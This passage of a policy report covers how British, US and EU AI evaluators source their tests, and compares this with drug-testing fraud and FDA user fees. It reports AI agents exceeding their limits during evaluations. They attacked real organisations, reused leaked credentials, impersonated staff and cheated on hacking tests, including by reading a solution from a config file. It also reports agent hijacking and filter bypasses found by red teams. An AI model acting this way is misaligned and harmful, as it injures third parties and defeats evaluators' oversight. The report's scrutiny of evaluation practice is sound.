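Sharing a supplier makes it more likely that several labs will be exposed at once. Suppose three labs each build their own test environment, and each has a 5 per cent chance of leaving it open to the internet. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be open at once about one time in 8,000 (0.05³). If they all use one supplier with the same 5 per cent chance of error, all three will be open one time in 20. The average number of exposed labs is 0.15 in both cases. A specialist may well make fewer mistakes than a lab would, which would lower that average, but each mistake would still affect all its customers.

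Failures in a shared environment are also harder to notice, because no lab sees its environment behaving differently from everyone else's, which would give it a reason to investigate. In this case, the first warning came from a customer's search of its own logs, which it did only because another lab had had an unrelated accident.

A common supplier does have one advantage once somebody finds the fault. Irregular told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic and could repair the environment for all its customers at once. Three labs that had each built their own environment might have taken months to learn from one another.

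The fault could also have distorted scores. A model with unexpected internet access might find help online and score higher, or waste its budget attacking the wrong company and score lower. Neither Anthropic's first disclosure nor OpenAI's says whether any published result needed correcting.

Anthropic and OpenAI both described a fictional target whose name matched a real web address. They may have been using the same exercise. If so, Irregular gave competing labs the same task, and a government customer would want to know whether it had bought that task too. An open connection in Irregular's hosting would not necessarily affect a customer who runs the tasks elsewhere. But the fictional company's name is part of the task, so only that customer's own network controls would protect the real company at the matching address.

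### Whether the fault reached AISI

No public evidence shows that Irregular's fault affected AISI's tests, but AISI has not clearly ruled it out. AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August, which covers a separate accident, does not mention Irregular. The labs did not say in their disclosures whether any government customer was affected, and neither did Irregular in its comments to Reuters and The Record.

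The same open connection seems unlikely to have existed at AISI, which runs its tests on its own systems. AISI also said that it already had fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the one that went wrong. In early July it had described using advanced models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. But AISI buys tasks from Irregular and published joint research with the firm in early 2026, and it is unclear whose machines all of that work ran on. In August AISI said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it might have missed. That audit could settle the question if it covers tasks from Irregular.

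Even with separate machines, a public body may miss the same problems its supplier missed. If a task's designers never consider that a model might mistake a real company for a fictional one, they won't tell the model what to do in that case or set the grader to record it. AISI's staff could then run the task correctly on a secure network and still learn nothing about how the model behaves when it encounters a real target.

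### AISI's own incident

AISI's accident in the same week had a different cause. AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one (it does not say who built them) and had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the labs' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. Between 25 and 28 July, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

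| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3 per cent, but these are poor estimates of how the two models would behave elsewhere. Most of the misbehaviour came from a sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which left public messages, accounts and other material that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access credential that another lab's agent had left in public. The runs were therefore not independent of one another, and one bad run may have led to several more.

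AISI listed several causes. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the task appear unsolvable by the intended route, though the model also misbehaved in runs with sound instructions. The models had no instructions about what they must not do on the internet. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with weaker models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. It already had some warning, because on 21 July it reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

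General security monitoring detected the incident on 28 July by flagging unusual traffic leaving a test system. AISI stopped the runs within an hour. It cut off all users' access to the models later that day and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI credits the lack of real-world harm largely to people outside the institute. The software project's maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment.

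AISI then paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. It reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of evaluations, and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work. AISI called this a first phase, after which it could resume most, but not all, of its evaluations.

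The pause lasted about two months and was in effect during the September dispute over access to new models. Even if the labs had offered those models on time, AISI might not have been able to run its most demanding hacking tests on them. AISI did continue some work, and on 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

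Public ownership did not make AISI's test safe. Irregular made its mistake by accident and AISI by choice, but neither had anyone watching the runs closely enough to stop a model in time. AISI said its settings were common practice, so evaluators with no supplier in common can still fail in similar ways. AISI found its problem in three days and published its own 35-page technical report within another week, whereas most of what outsiders know about Irregular's fault comes from Irregular's customers.

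### Who had to tell whom

None of the disclosures from AISI, Anthropic or OpenAI cites a law or contract that required it. The Record described legal liability and disclosure standards as unresolved. Irregular and the three labs did not answer its questions about whether any victims were considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch.

The organisations whose systems the models entered had the strongest claim to a warning. The two that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Data breach laws commonly require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, which is little use if it doesn't know about one. Occasionally the victim does notice. In *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the research group Epoch AI reported three events in October 2026 in which agents probed its site and impersonated staff during an evaluation involving another firm, Trajectory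 Labs. The agents accessed no private data.

The labs also depended on their testers to tell them about incidents. AISI detected its incident on 28 July and informed OpenAI on 3 August, a day before publishing. That took six days, compared with Irregular's two, although AISI first had to find OpenAI's single affected run among the 122.

Irregular's other customers were in a weaker position. By 4 August the firm had told OpenAI about related incidents at other labs, so its confidentiality agreements, whatever they contain, did not prevent all such warnings. It isn't publicly known whether Irregular also warned the British government. AISI could have learned of the fault by 30 July, when Anthropic posted about it, but a customer that relies on other customers' posts won't learn of faults they don't disclose.

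Confidentiality could still limit what a government learns. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents was unreleased, and its transcripts would reveal a good deal about what it can do, so a lab has good reason to forbid a supplier to share them. But a government customer mainly needs to know which environments were open and for how long, and whether its own tasks have the same flaws. A supplier could share that information without naming a client, although the customer could often guess because there are so few large labs.

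DSIT's last published contract with Irregular ended in June 2025, thirteen months before the fault came to light, but in April 2026 AISI was still using tasks it had built with Irregular. Any duty Irregular had to report faults may therefore have ended with the contract, while the tests were still in use.

New rules may come from the labs themselves. AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, how it assesses testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and how testers should report incidents. These are sensible precautions after the summer's failures, but they could also give a company under test more control over the conditions in which AISI examines its models.

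## Where the US and EU evaluators get their tests

CAISI, the US government's AI evaluator, depends less on specialist security firms than AISI does, at least in its published work. It mostly uses benchmarks, which are published test suites that anyone can run, and tasks its own staff wrote or assembled. The EU's AI Office is buying many of its tests from contractors.

### One CAISI evaluation, test by test

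In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published three weeks later, reports nine tests of ability. The figures below are percentages.

| Test | Task | Maker | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks | Carnegie Mellon researchers | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
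| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hard capture-the-flag tasks | CAISI, from an Arizona State University platform | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | CAISI | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real faults in public code | OpenAI | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | OpenAI | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
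| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | New York University researchers | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition maths | CAISI, from a mock exam | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition maths | CAISI, from a Princeton contest | 95.5 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition maths | CAISI, from a Stanford contest | 97.8 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 98.7 |

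CAISI names who built the tests but not who funded them. OpenAI presumably paid for its two tests and American taxpayers for CAISI's five. The funders of the two university tests are unknown.

OpenAI's tests gave its own model no visible advantage, since GPT-5.5 scored below both Anthropic models on each of them. The choice of tests had a larger effect. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Mythos Preview on the capture-the-flag tasks but far behind it on ExploitBench, so an evaluator who ran only one of the two could have rated either model better at hacking, depending on which it ran.

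PortBench is the only one of the nine tests that CAISI keeps private. GLM-5.2 came within six points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but was 36 points behind on PortBench. CAISI calls PortBench uncontaminated and used it to dispute Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 codes about as well as recent Claude models. Contamination of the public test could explain why the gap is smaller there, but so could the tasks, since rewriting a whole program, as PortBench requires, is harder than fixing one fault, as SWE-Bench Verified does. Z.ai cannot check which explanation is right because it has no access to PortBench.

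CAISI also wrote three private tests of security and safeguards. One measures whether an attacker can hijack a model through a planted email or document, and the other two measure whether the model answers dangerous requests about hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that asked it to build attacks step by step.

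The report lists many of the settings that can change a score. For the maths tests CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to rule out errors in its own set-up. It ran the agentic tests on Inspect, AISI's software, so a fault in Inspect could affect both governments' results.

CAISI didn't need anyone's permission to test GLM-5.2, because it could download the model and run it on its own servers. For comparison, CAISI ran the ability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the outer layer of safeguards that the public versions have. Only the labs could supply those versions, so CAISI needed American labs' cooperation even for a report on a Chinese model.

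CAISI has changed its hacking tests as models improved. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Chinese model, on the public suites CVE-Bench and Cybench, but now treats both as historical. CAISI also found that some agents had cheated on Cybench by using a solution left in a configuration file.

At least one contractor has supplied CAISI too. SecureBio (2026), which builds biology tests for AI, mentions an earlier CAISI award for biological threat evaluations. CAISI describes the biology test in the GLM-5.2 report as its own, and it is unclear whether SecureBio contributed to it.

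### From nine scores to one

CAISI combines the results with a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. Its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gave that model 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260 (CAISI, 2026). The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

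CAISI's total gave equal weight to five fields, and to every test within each field. Of the nine tests CAISI listed, three covered maths and only one, ARC-AGI-2, covered abstract reasoning. Unless CAISI also counted older abstract reasoning tests, ARC-AGI-2 carried as much weight as all the maths tests together. DeepSeek's model scored 46 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, against 63 for Claude Opus 4.6, but beat Opus 4.6 on every maths test, so this weighting lowered DeepSeek's total. The choice is defensible because strong models now get nearly all the maths right, so those tests barely separate them.

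DeepSeek's model was about two months behind the leading American models on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, and about eight months behind on CAISI's tests. CAISI is an office of the US government, which has an interest in an American lead, and public funding does not remove that interest. In CAISI's favour, it says it fixed its set of tests before it saw the results. DeepSeek's model was also well behind on ARC-AGI-2, a test from an outside body, the ARC Prize Foundation.

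### The agreements with labs

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, access to new models before and after release under agreements made in 2024. The cooperation continued after the administration and the institute's name changed. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* summarises tests by CAISI and AISI that both labs described in October 2025. CAISI found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's tool for carrying out tasks on the web. It combined them with a technique for hijacking agents, and in about half its attempts it could take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI and AISI also found ways round the filters on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic changed the filters' design as a result.

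The labs published those findings themselves, and each described a fault that had been found and fixed. Those accounts may be accurate, but a lab has less reason to publish a finding it hasn't fixed. CAISI's detailed reports on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 cover foreign companies that have no agreement to protect, and include American models for comparison. CAISI's predecessor did publish an evaluation of an American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, jointly with its British counterpart in November 2024.

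The May 2026 agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and related research, according to Axios. That description leaves open who may publish what. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, promised "independent, rigorous measurement science". Fall had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee whom the administration reportedly pushed out after four days.

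The companies also help to develop the methods. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes its work with other developers on shared ways to evaluate models, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft also contributes to MLCommons, a non-profit that produces safety benchmarks. The labs have a growing commercial interest in the scores, because CAISI has agreed to support the evaluation of AI that federal agencies buy, according to NIST, the standards institute that houses it.

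### Scale AI

For a time, the US government planned to let a private firm do much of the testing. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, FedScoop reported in *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale's main business was supplying data for training AI models.

The institute and Scale's research arm would develop the tests together, in subjects such as maths, reasoning and coding. A developer could then have its model tested by Scale and choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build costly testing infrastructure and still fail to meet demand.

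That argument had some force for small developers, who had no agreement with the institute. But developers could withhold embarrassing scores, so the government would have seen a flattering selection of results. Scale's main business, writing training data, also created a risk of contamination, because test material could end up in that data. An outsider would find it hard to confirm that Scale had kept the two apart.

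In June 2025 Meta bought a large stake in Scale. After that, Meta's competitors would have had to show unreleased models to a firm Meta partly owned, and Meta's own models would have gone to an evaluator with a financial interest in Meta's success.

It is unclear what became of the agreement. CAISI itself ran the tests in its GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 reports and does not credit Scale with any part in them. But CAISI's combined measure of overall ability still includes older results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that Scale created with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The Meta deal did not deter other governments from working with Scale. In October 2025, Scale AI (2025) announced a partnership with South Korea's AI Safety Institute.

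### The White House framework and the search for trusted evaluators

On 4 August 2026, the day AISI and OpenAI disclosed their incidents, the White House showed Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs a voluntary framework for evaluating models before release. According to CyberScoop, some outlets reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. If it stays unpublished, the labs would know what the government expected of a test, but outsiders could not judge whether a test met those expectations.

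The administration wanted the industry to police itself, so labs and officials began to argue about who should do the outside testing. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes the dispute as of September. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluation groups were too close to the leading labs. Critics singled out people at METR, which had investigated the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems. They objected to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long been concerned with AI risk. They also pointed out that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR.

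METR replied that it takes no money from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the field has always been small and that people from labs are well placed to evaluate models. Taking no money from labs puts METR in a better position than a firm that sells tests to them, but its reply doesn't address the personal ties, which AISI also has.

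The alternatives also had problems. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many evaluations measure only performance and ignore, for instance, how often a model writes insecure code. His criticism is reasonable, but his firm sells evaluations. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review one another's models. Competitors would look hard for faults, but few labs would want a rival to study an unreleased model. A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack.

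OpenAI offered a voluntary scheme for reporting incidents, with outside auditors for complex cases. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, welcomed such efforts but thought relying on companies' goodwill was not enough.

### What the AI Office may do

European law lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model without relying on that goodwill. Article 92 of the AI Act, in the text that Better Regulation reproduces, gives two grounds for doing so. The Office may check whether the provider complies with the Act if the information it has already demanded is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, which include large-scale harm to public health or security, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states.

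These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or ask it to withdraw the model. Detailed rules on access and experts followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office normally sends such a request before evaluating a model for compliance, because it must first find the provider's information insufficient.

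The European Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, some of whom may come from its scientific panel, for which it has recruited 60 people. Panel members must declare any relevant interests, and during their term they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, according to Springlex's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025). This rule would still allow someone to join a week after leaving a lab. The draft rules for evaluations, published in March 2026, also cover experts' conflicts of interest from the previous 12 months, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reported. The final text may differ.

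Labs still control much of the evaluation process even when regulators have legal access. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that providers decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and need not disclose that these are choices. The article proposes a public list of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating what the labs choose. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the labs, and the AI Office has sought experts' views on embedded evaluations.

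### The AI Office's contractors

In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for €9.08 million of technical help, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divided the work into six lots. Five covered particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and wider effects on society. The sixth was for software and cloud support to run agentic tests.

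For each risk, the contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm might happen and what level of ability should cause concern. It then builds new tests that are "private to the Commission", adapts public ones, writes a procedure for assessing the risk and briefs the Office on new developments. As in Britain's contract with Pattern Labs, one supplier helps decide what to test and then builds the tests. Because the new tests must be private, the contractor should not be able to sell them to a lab, but it could still use what it learned in making them.

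A group led by the non-profit FAR.AI won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) names SecureBio and SaferAI as its partners, with three subcontractors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on manipulation. Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, won the work on effects on society. None of these announcements names the winner of the hacking lot.

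SecureBio must adapt its existing Virology Capabilities Test for the Commission, write new biology tests, check their quality and measure how well human experts do on them. The British contracts for cyber ranges also allowed one supplier to provide the test, the quality control and the human baseline. CAISI has used SecureBio too, so a mistake in SecureBio's approach could affect two governments.

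The tender's short public description sets no condition about a contractor's other customers, though the full documents may. The strict rules for panel members apply to people the Commission appoints, and it isn't clear that anything similar binds a firm that only builds a test.

The contracts for the first lot run for three years from early 2026. The winners' announcements describe planned work, and there are no finished tests to judge yet. The AI Office has some testing experience of its own. In 2025, it and two other members of an international network ran the agentic hacking tests in a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

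Labs will supply some of the evidence too. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for labs to use qualified independent evaluators and pass their reports to the AI Office. In its action plan, the European Commission noted that most leading evaluators are outside the EU. It promised criteria for choosing evaluators and planned a European evaluation centre for 2027, which must cover cybersecurity. The centre is meant to help labs comply with the law and to support the AI Office, which enforces it. If labs pay for the centre's work, the EU will have created the same conflict of interest that Britain has with Irregular.

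### The three systems compared

| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of tests | Security firms, AISI staff, public competitions | CAISI staff, universities, OpenAI, some contractors | Contractors, public tests, reports from labs' outside evaluators |
| Access to models | Labs' consent | Labs' consent, under signed agreements | Legal right, with fines for refusal |
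| Disclosure of suppliers | Names and contract values, sometimes late | Maker of each test in published reports | Value and subject of the tender; some winners have announced themselves |

The EU has the strongest right to examine a model but has published the least about the tests it will use. Britain publishes the most about its purchases, but nobody outside AISI can match the contracts to scores. The GLM-5.2 report names the maker of each test beside its result, including for private tests, so readers can look for signs that a test maker's own model did unusually well. AISI could name the makers of its 95 capture-the-flag tasks in the same way without revealing the tasks.

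## Drug regulation and the laboratories that manufacturers pay

Drug regulators have relied for decades on tests that drug manufacturers pay for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medicine, but it doesn't do the testing. The agency reads full reports of the clinical studies and weighs the drug's benefits against its risks, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians. The manufacturer pays for those studies and for the animal tests that precede them, and it often hires a contract laboratory, a firm that runs tests for a fee. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gets evidence about pesticides in the same way.

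Having manufacturers pay for drug tests saves public money, and a company that expects to profit from a drug has good reason to pay. But a contract laboratory that displeases its clients may lose them, and a regulator that sees only the final report can't tell how the laboratory produced it.

### Industrial Bio-Test

Joseph Calandra founded Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) near Chicago in 1953, and it became the largest private testing laboratory in the country. *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) reports that IBT conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies and did 35 to 40 per cent of all the tests in private American laboratories. *Faking It*, Schneider's 1983 magazine investigation, reports that the Pentagon paid IBT more than $8 million for research on irradiated beef and that the FDA spent about $400,000 on four studies in 1974. Buying studies from IBT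 did not alert the FDA to conditions at the laboratory.

After 1970, stricter pesticide rules brought IBT more work than it could handle. Schneider's account of what followed draws on grand jury testimony by IBT's staff, and the defendants denied the charges. In one animal room, which the staff called the Swamp, a faulty watering system sprayed the cages and flooded the floor. In one two-year study, four out of five animals died there. Many bodies rotted before anyone could examine them, so IBT often couldn't tell whether the test substance had killed an animal.

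IBT also invented results. Syntex, the maker of the arthritis drug naproxen, had ordered a 24-month study in rats. IBT killed the rats after 22 months without telling Syntex. When a technician, Philip Smith, went to write the report, he found that nobody had done the final blood and urine tests. He left those tables blank and said he would not sign. The finished report contained a full set of values and his name. Later, IBT's pathologist, Donovan Gordon, saw damage in the rats' stomachs and attributed it to the drug. He then looked up the blood values in the report, not knowing they were invented, and changed his conclusion because they were normal.

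The client was more closely involved in a study of TCC, an antibacterial ingredient in soap. Paul Wright, who ran IBT's rat studies, had come from Monsanto, the maker of TCC, and went back there while the study was running. According to the testimony, he told a technician to replace dead rats and keep no record of it. Gordon found that TCC damaged the rats' testicles, and a pathologist hired by Monsanto agreed. Monsanto's staff criticised the finding at several meetings. Calandra then replaced it with a statement that the tissue had decomposed too far to interpret. Gordon signed because he wanted to keep his job. The FDA later approved higher levels of TCC in some soaps.

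Monsanto also influenced how IBT described its results on PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. In a 1975 draft report, IBT called one of them "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked for the wording "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and Calandra agreed. Rosner and Markowitz, who found the exchange in the companies' letters, have both served as expert witnesses against Monsanto in lawsuits over PCBs.

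Some clients were victims of IBT, because they wanted and paid for honest tests but did not get them. In 1971 a Syntex toxicologist told IBT that regulators would reject IBT's first naproxen report, and asked for a corrected one. Six companies later sued IBT and its owner, the chemicals manufacturer Nalco, for breach of contract, and settled out of court.

### How the FDA found out

After the Senate held hearings on falsified drug research in 1975, Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the FDA, began spot-checking recent test reports, including the naproxen study. It recorded no cancer in any of the rats. Some rats in any long study develop cancer naturally, so Gross was suspicious of the result. In April 1976, four years after the FDA received the report, he visited IBT to compare it with the raw data and found that rats listed as dead in one part of the study were alive in another.

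Schneider writes that IBT began shredding its records. The FDA couldn't compel the company to hand over documents and passed the case in 1977 to the Justice Department, which eventually seized 30,000 of them. The raw data on several pesticides was already gone.

Manufacturers had used more than 10,000 of IBT's studies to get products onto the American market. Government scientists treated nearly 2,000 of these as primary evidence and, by Schneider's account, judged the vast majority of those invalid. A brief 1983 news report in The Christian Science Monitor, *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers*, says the EPA had found 801 tests on 140 chemicals invalid. These totals do not show how many studies IBT faked, because the EPA counted a study as invalid if the raw data did not support the report or if the manufacturer had chosen not to audit it.

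An invalid study doesn't show whether the product is safe. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that other laboratories had since found the four products in the criminal case safe. But the National Cancer Institute found in 1979 that toxaphene, an insecticide IBT had called harmless, caused liver cancer in mice, and the EPA cancelled most of its uses three years later. Monsanto says in *Testing fraud* (2005) that the audit invalidated some studies of its weedkiller Roundup and that the company repeated them all.

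At first the EPA searched each chemical's file for other evidence that could make up for an invalid study. This took so long that in 1982 the agency began to assume that an invalid study needed replacing unless the manufacturer persuaded it otherwise. In July 1983, seven years after Gross's first visit, it gave the makers of 34 pesticides 90 days to show that their products were safe or promise to show it later.

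On 21 October 1983 a court in Chicago convicted Wright and two other former IBT officials of mail fraud. It also convicted two of the three of making false statements to the government. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 1985. Monsanto had paid $1.4 million for Wright's defence. It had promoted him in 1977. Rosner and Markowitz cite a company memo showing that, in the same year, IBT's president told Monsanto he guessed the problems with its studies amounted to fraud.

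### Good Laboratory Practice

In November 1976 the FDA proposed rules for laboratories because its inspections had found problems in toxicology studies (FDA, 1984). It published the final rules, called Good Laboratory Practice, in December 1978 (FDA, 1978). The EPA adopted similar rules for pesticides and toxic substances in 1983, giving the allegations against IBT as the reason (EPA, 1983). The table matches the main requirements in the FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1987) to what went wrong at IBT.

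| Failure at IBT | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Staff ended a 24-month study early without telling the client | An approved written protocol; the study director must explain and sign any change |
| Staff filled in values for tests that nobody had done | Staff record data promptly, with a date and signature; corrections must leave the first entry legible |
| Technicians replaced dead rats without recording it | Staff identify individual animals in long studies |
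| Managers removed a pathologist's finding | The final report includes each scientist's own signed report |
| Nobody outside the study compared the report with the data | A quality assurance unit, separate from the study's staff, inspects the work and checks the report |
| IBT shredded records | The laboratory keeps an archive for a fixed period |
| The FDA accepted reports without seeing the laboratory | The laboratory admits inspectors, and the FDA can disqualify it |

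Under these rules, anyone who invented the naproxen blood values would also have had to forge the daily records, and the quality unit would have had to miss or ignore the forgery. The rules make fraud harder to commit and easier to trace, but not impossible. In 1991 the EPA announced that it was investigating Craven Laboratories, a Texas firm, over allegedly falsified pesticide data.

By 1984 FDA inspectors had found that most toxicology laboratories followed the rules. The agency then reduced paperwork and eased some requirements on quality assurance and protocols (FDA, *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations*, 1987).

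The manufacturer still chose and paid the laboratory, an arrangement that an experiment in India later changed for pollution auditors. The quality unit's staff also worked for the laboratory. *Pesticides Regulation* (Aidala, 1983) describes two bills introduced in Congress in 1983 that would have gone further. One would have required safety data from a third party before the EPA could approve a pesticide, and the other would have had the EPA maintain its own testing facility. Neither had become law by May 1984.

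### Bias without fraud

A laboratory can follow all these rules and still run a study that favours its client. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable results and conclusions more often than other studies did. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Companies may sponsor trials of drugs that are more likely to work. They may also compare a new drug with a weak dose of an old one, or leave disappointing trials unpublished.

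A company can also keep safety data from the regulator. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* reports that three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious side effects of four drugs. A laboratory inspection might not uncover such failures, because the missing information may be in the company's own files.

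### Companies that pay the regulator

Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, manufacturers have also paid towards the FDA's own work. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows that fees covered $1.36 billion, or 77 per cent, of the $1.76 billion the agency spent on reviewing drugs that year. The share has stayed between 74 and 78 per cent since 2021.

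A company pays the FDA once when it submits an application and then every year for each approved product. Judging by the 2025 totals, a full application cost about $4.3 million and each product about $404,000 a year. The FDA pools the money, and the company owes the application fee whatever the agency decides. One application brings in about 0.3 per cent of a year's fees, so the FDA loses little by rejecting an applicant. The applicant also can't take the drug to another American regulator, whereas IBT's clients could always find another laboratory.

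Approving more drugs does not increase the FDA's budget, even though only approved drugs incur the annual fees, which are meant to provide 80 per cent of the revenue. The FDA sets its rates each year to reach a target total, so if it approves more products, the fee for each one falls.

A single manufacturer has little financial influence over the decision on its own drug, but the industry as a whole has a say in how fast the FDA works. The fee law must be renewed every five years, and before each renewal the FDA consults the industry, along with patients, doctors and others, about what it will promise in return for the fees. If Congress doesn't renew the law by 30 September 2027, the FDA will lose its authority to collect them, as BIO (2026), a lobby group for biotechnology companies, points out. The law also requires the FDA to spend a minimum amount of public money. In 2025 the minimum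 was $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million.

In return for the fees, the FDA aims to act on 90 per cent of applications by a deadline. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*, it has six months for drugs that qualify for a faster "priority" review and ten months for standard applications. For new types of drug, the clock starts after a 60-day check that the application is complete. Of the new types of drug submitted in 2024, the FDA met the deadline for 38 of 40 priority applications and 27 of the 29 standard applications that had fallen due. Rejecting a drug on time also counts as meeting the deadline. In the first round of review, the FDA approved 76 per cent of that year's priority applications and 68 per cent of standard ones.

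BIO credits the fees with largely ending the "drug lag", in which new medicines reached Americans later than patients elsewhere. But the deadlines may have affected the quality of the FDA's decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, reports that approvals clustered just before the deadlines after 1992, and that this clustering was associated with more safety problems after the drugs reached the market. FDA staff disputed the safety finding.

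The clustering is good evidence that deadlines influence when the FDA decides, but it is harder to show that they make its decisions worse. A drug still under review in the last few weeks before its deadline may be a difficult case, and might have caused more problems however long the review took. AISI also has limited time, but the lab sets the release date and can release the model before AISI has finished testing.

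### Powers that AI evaluators lack

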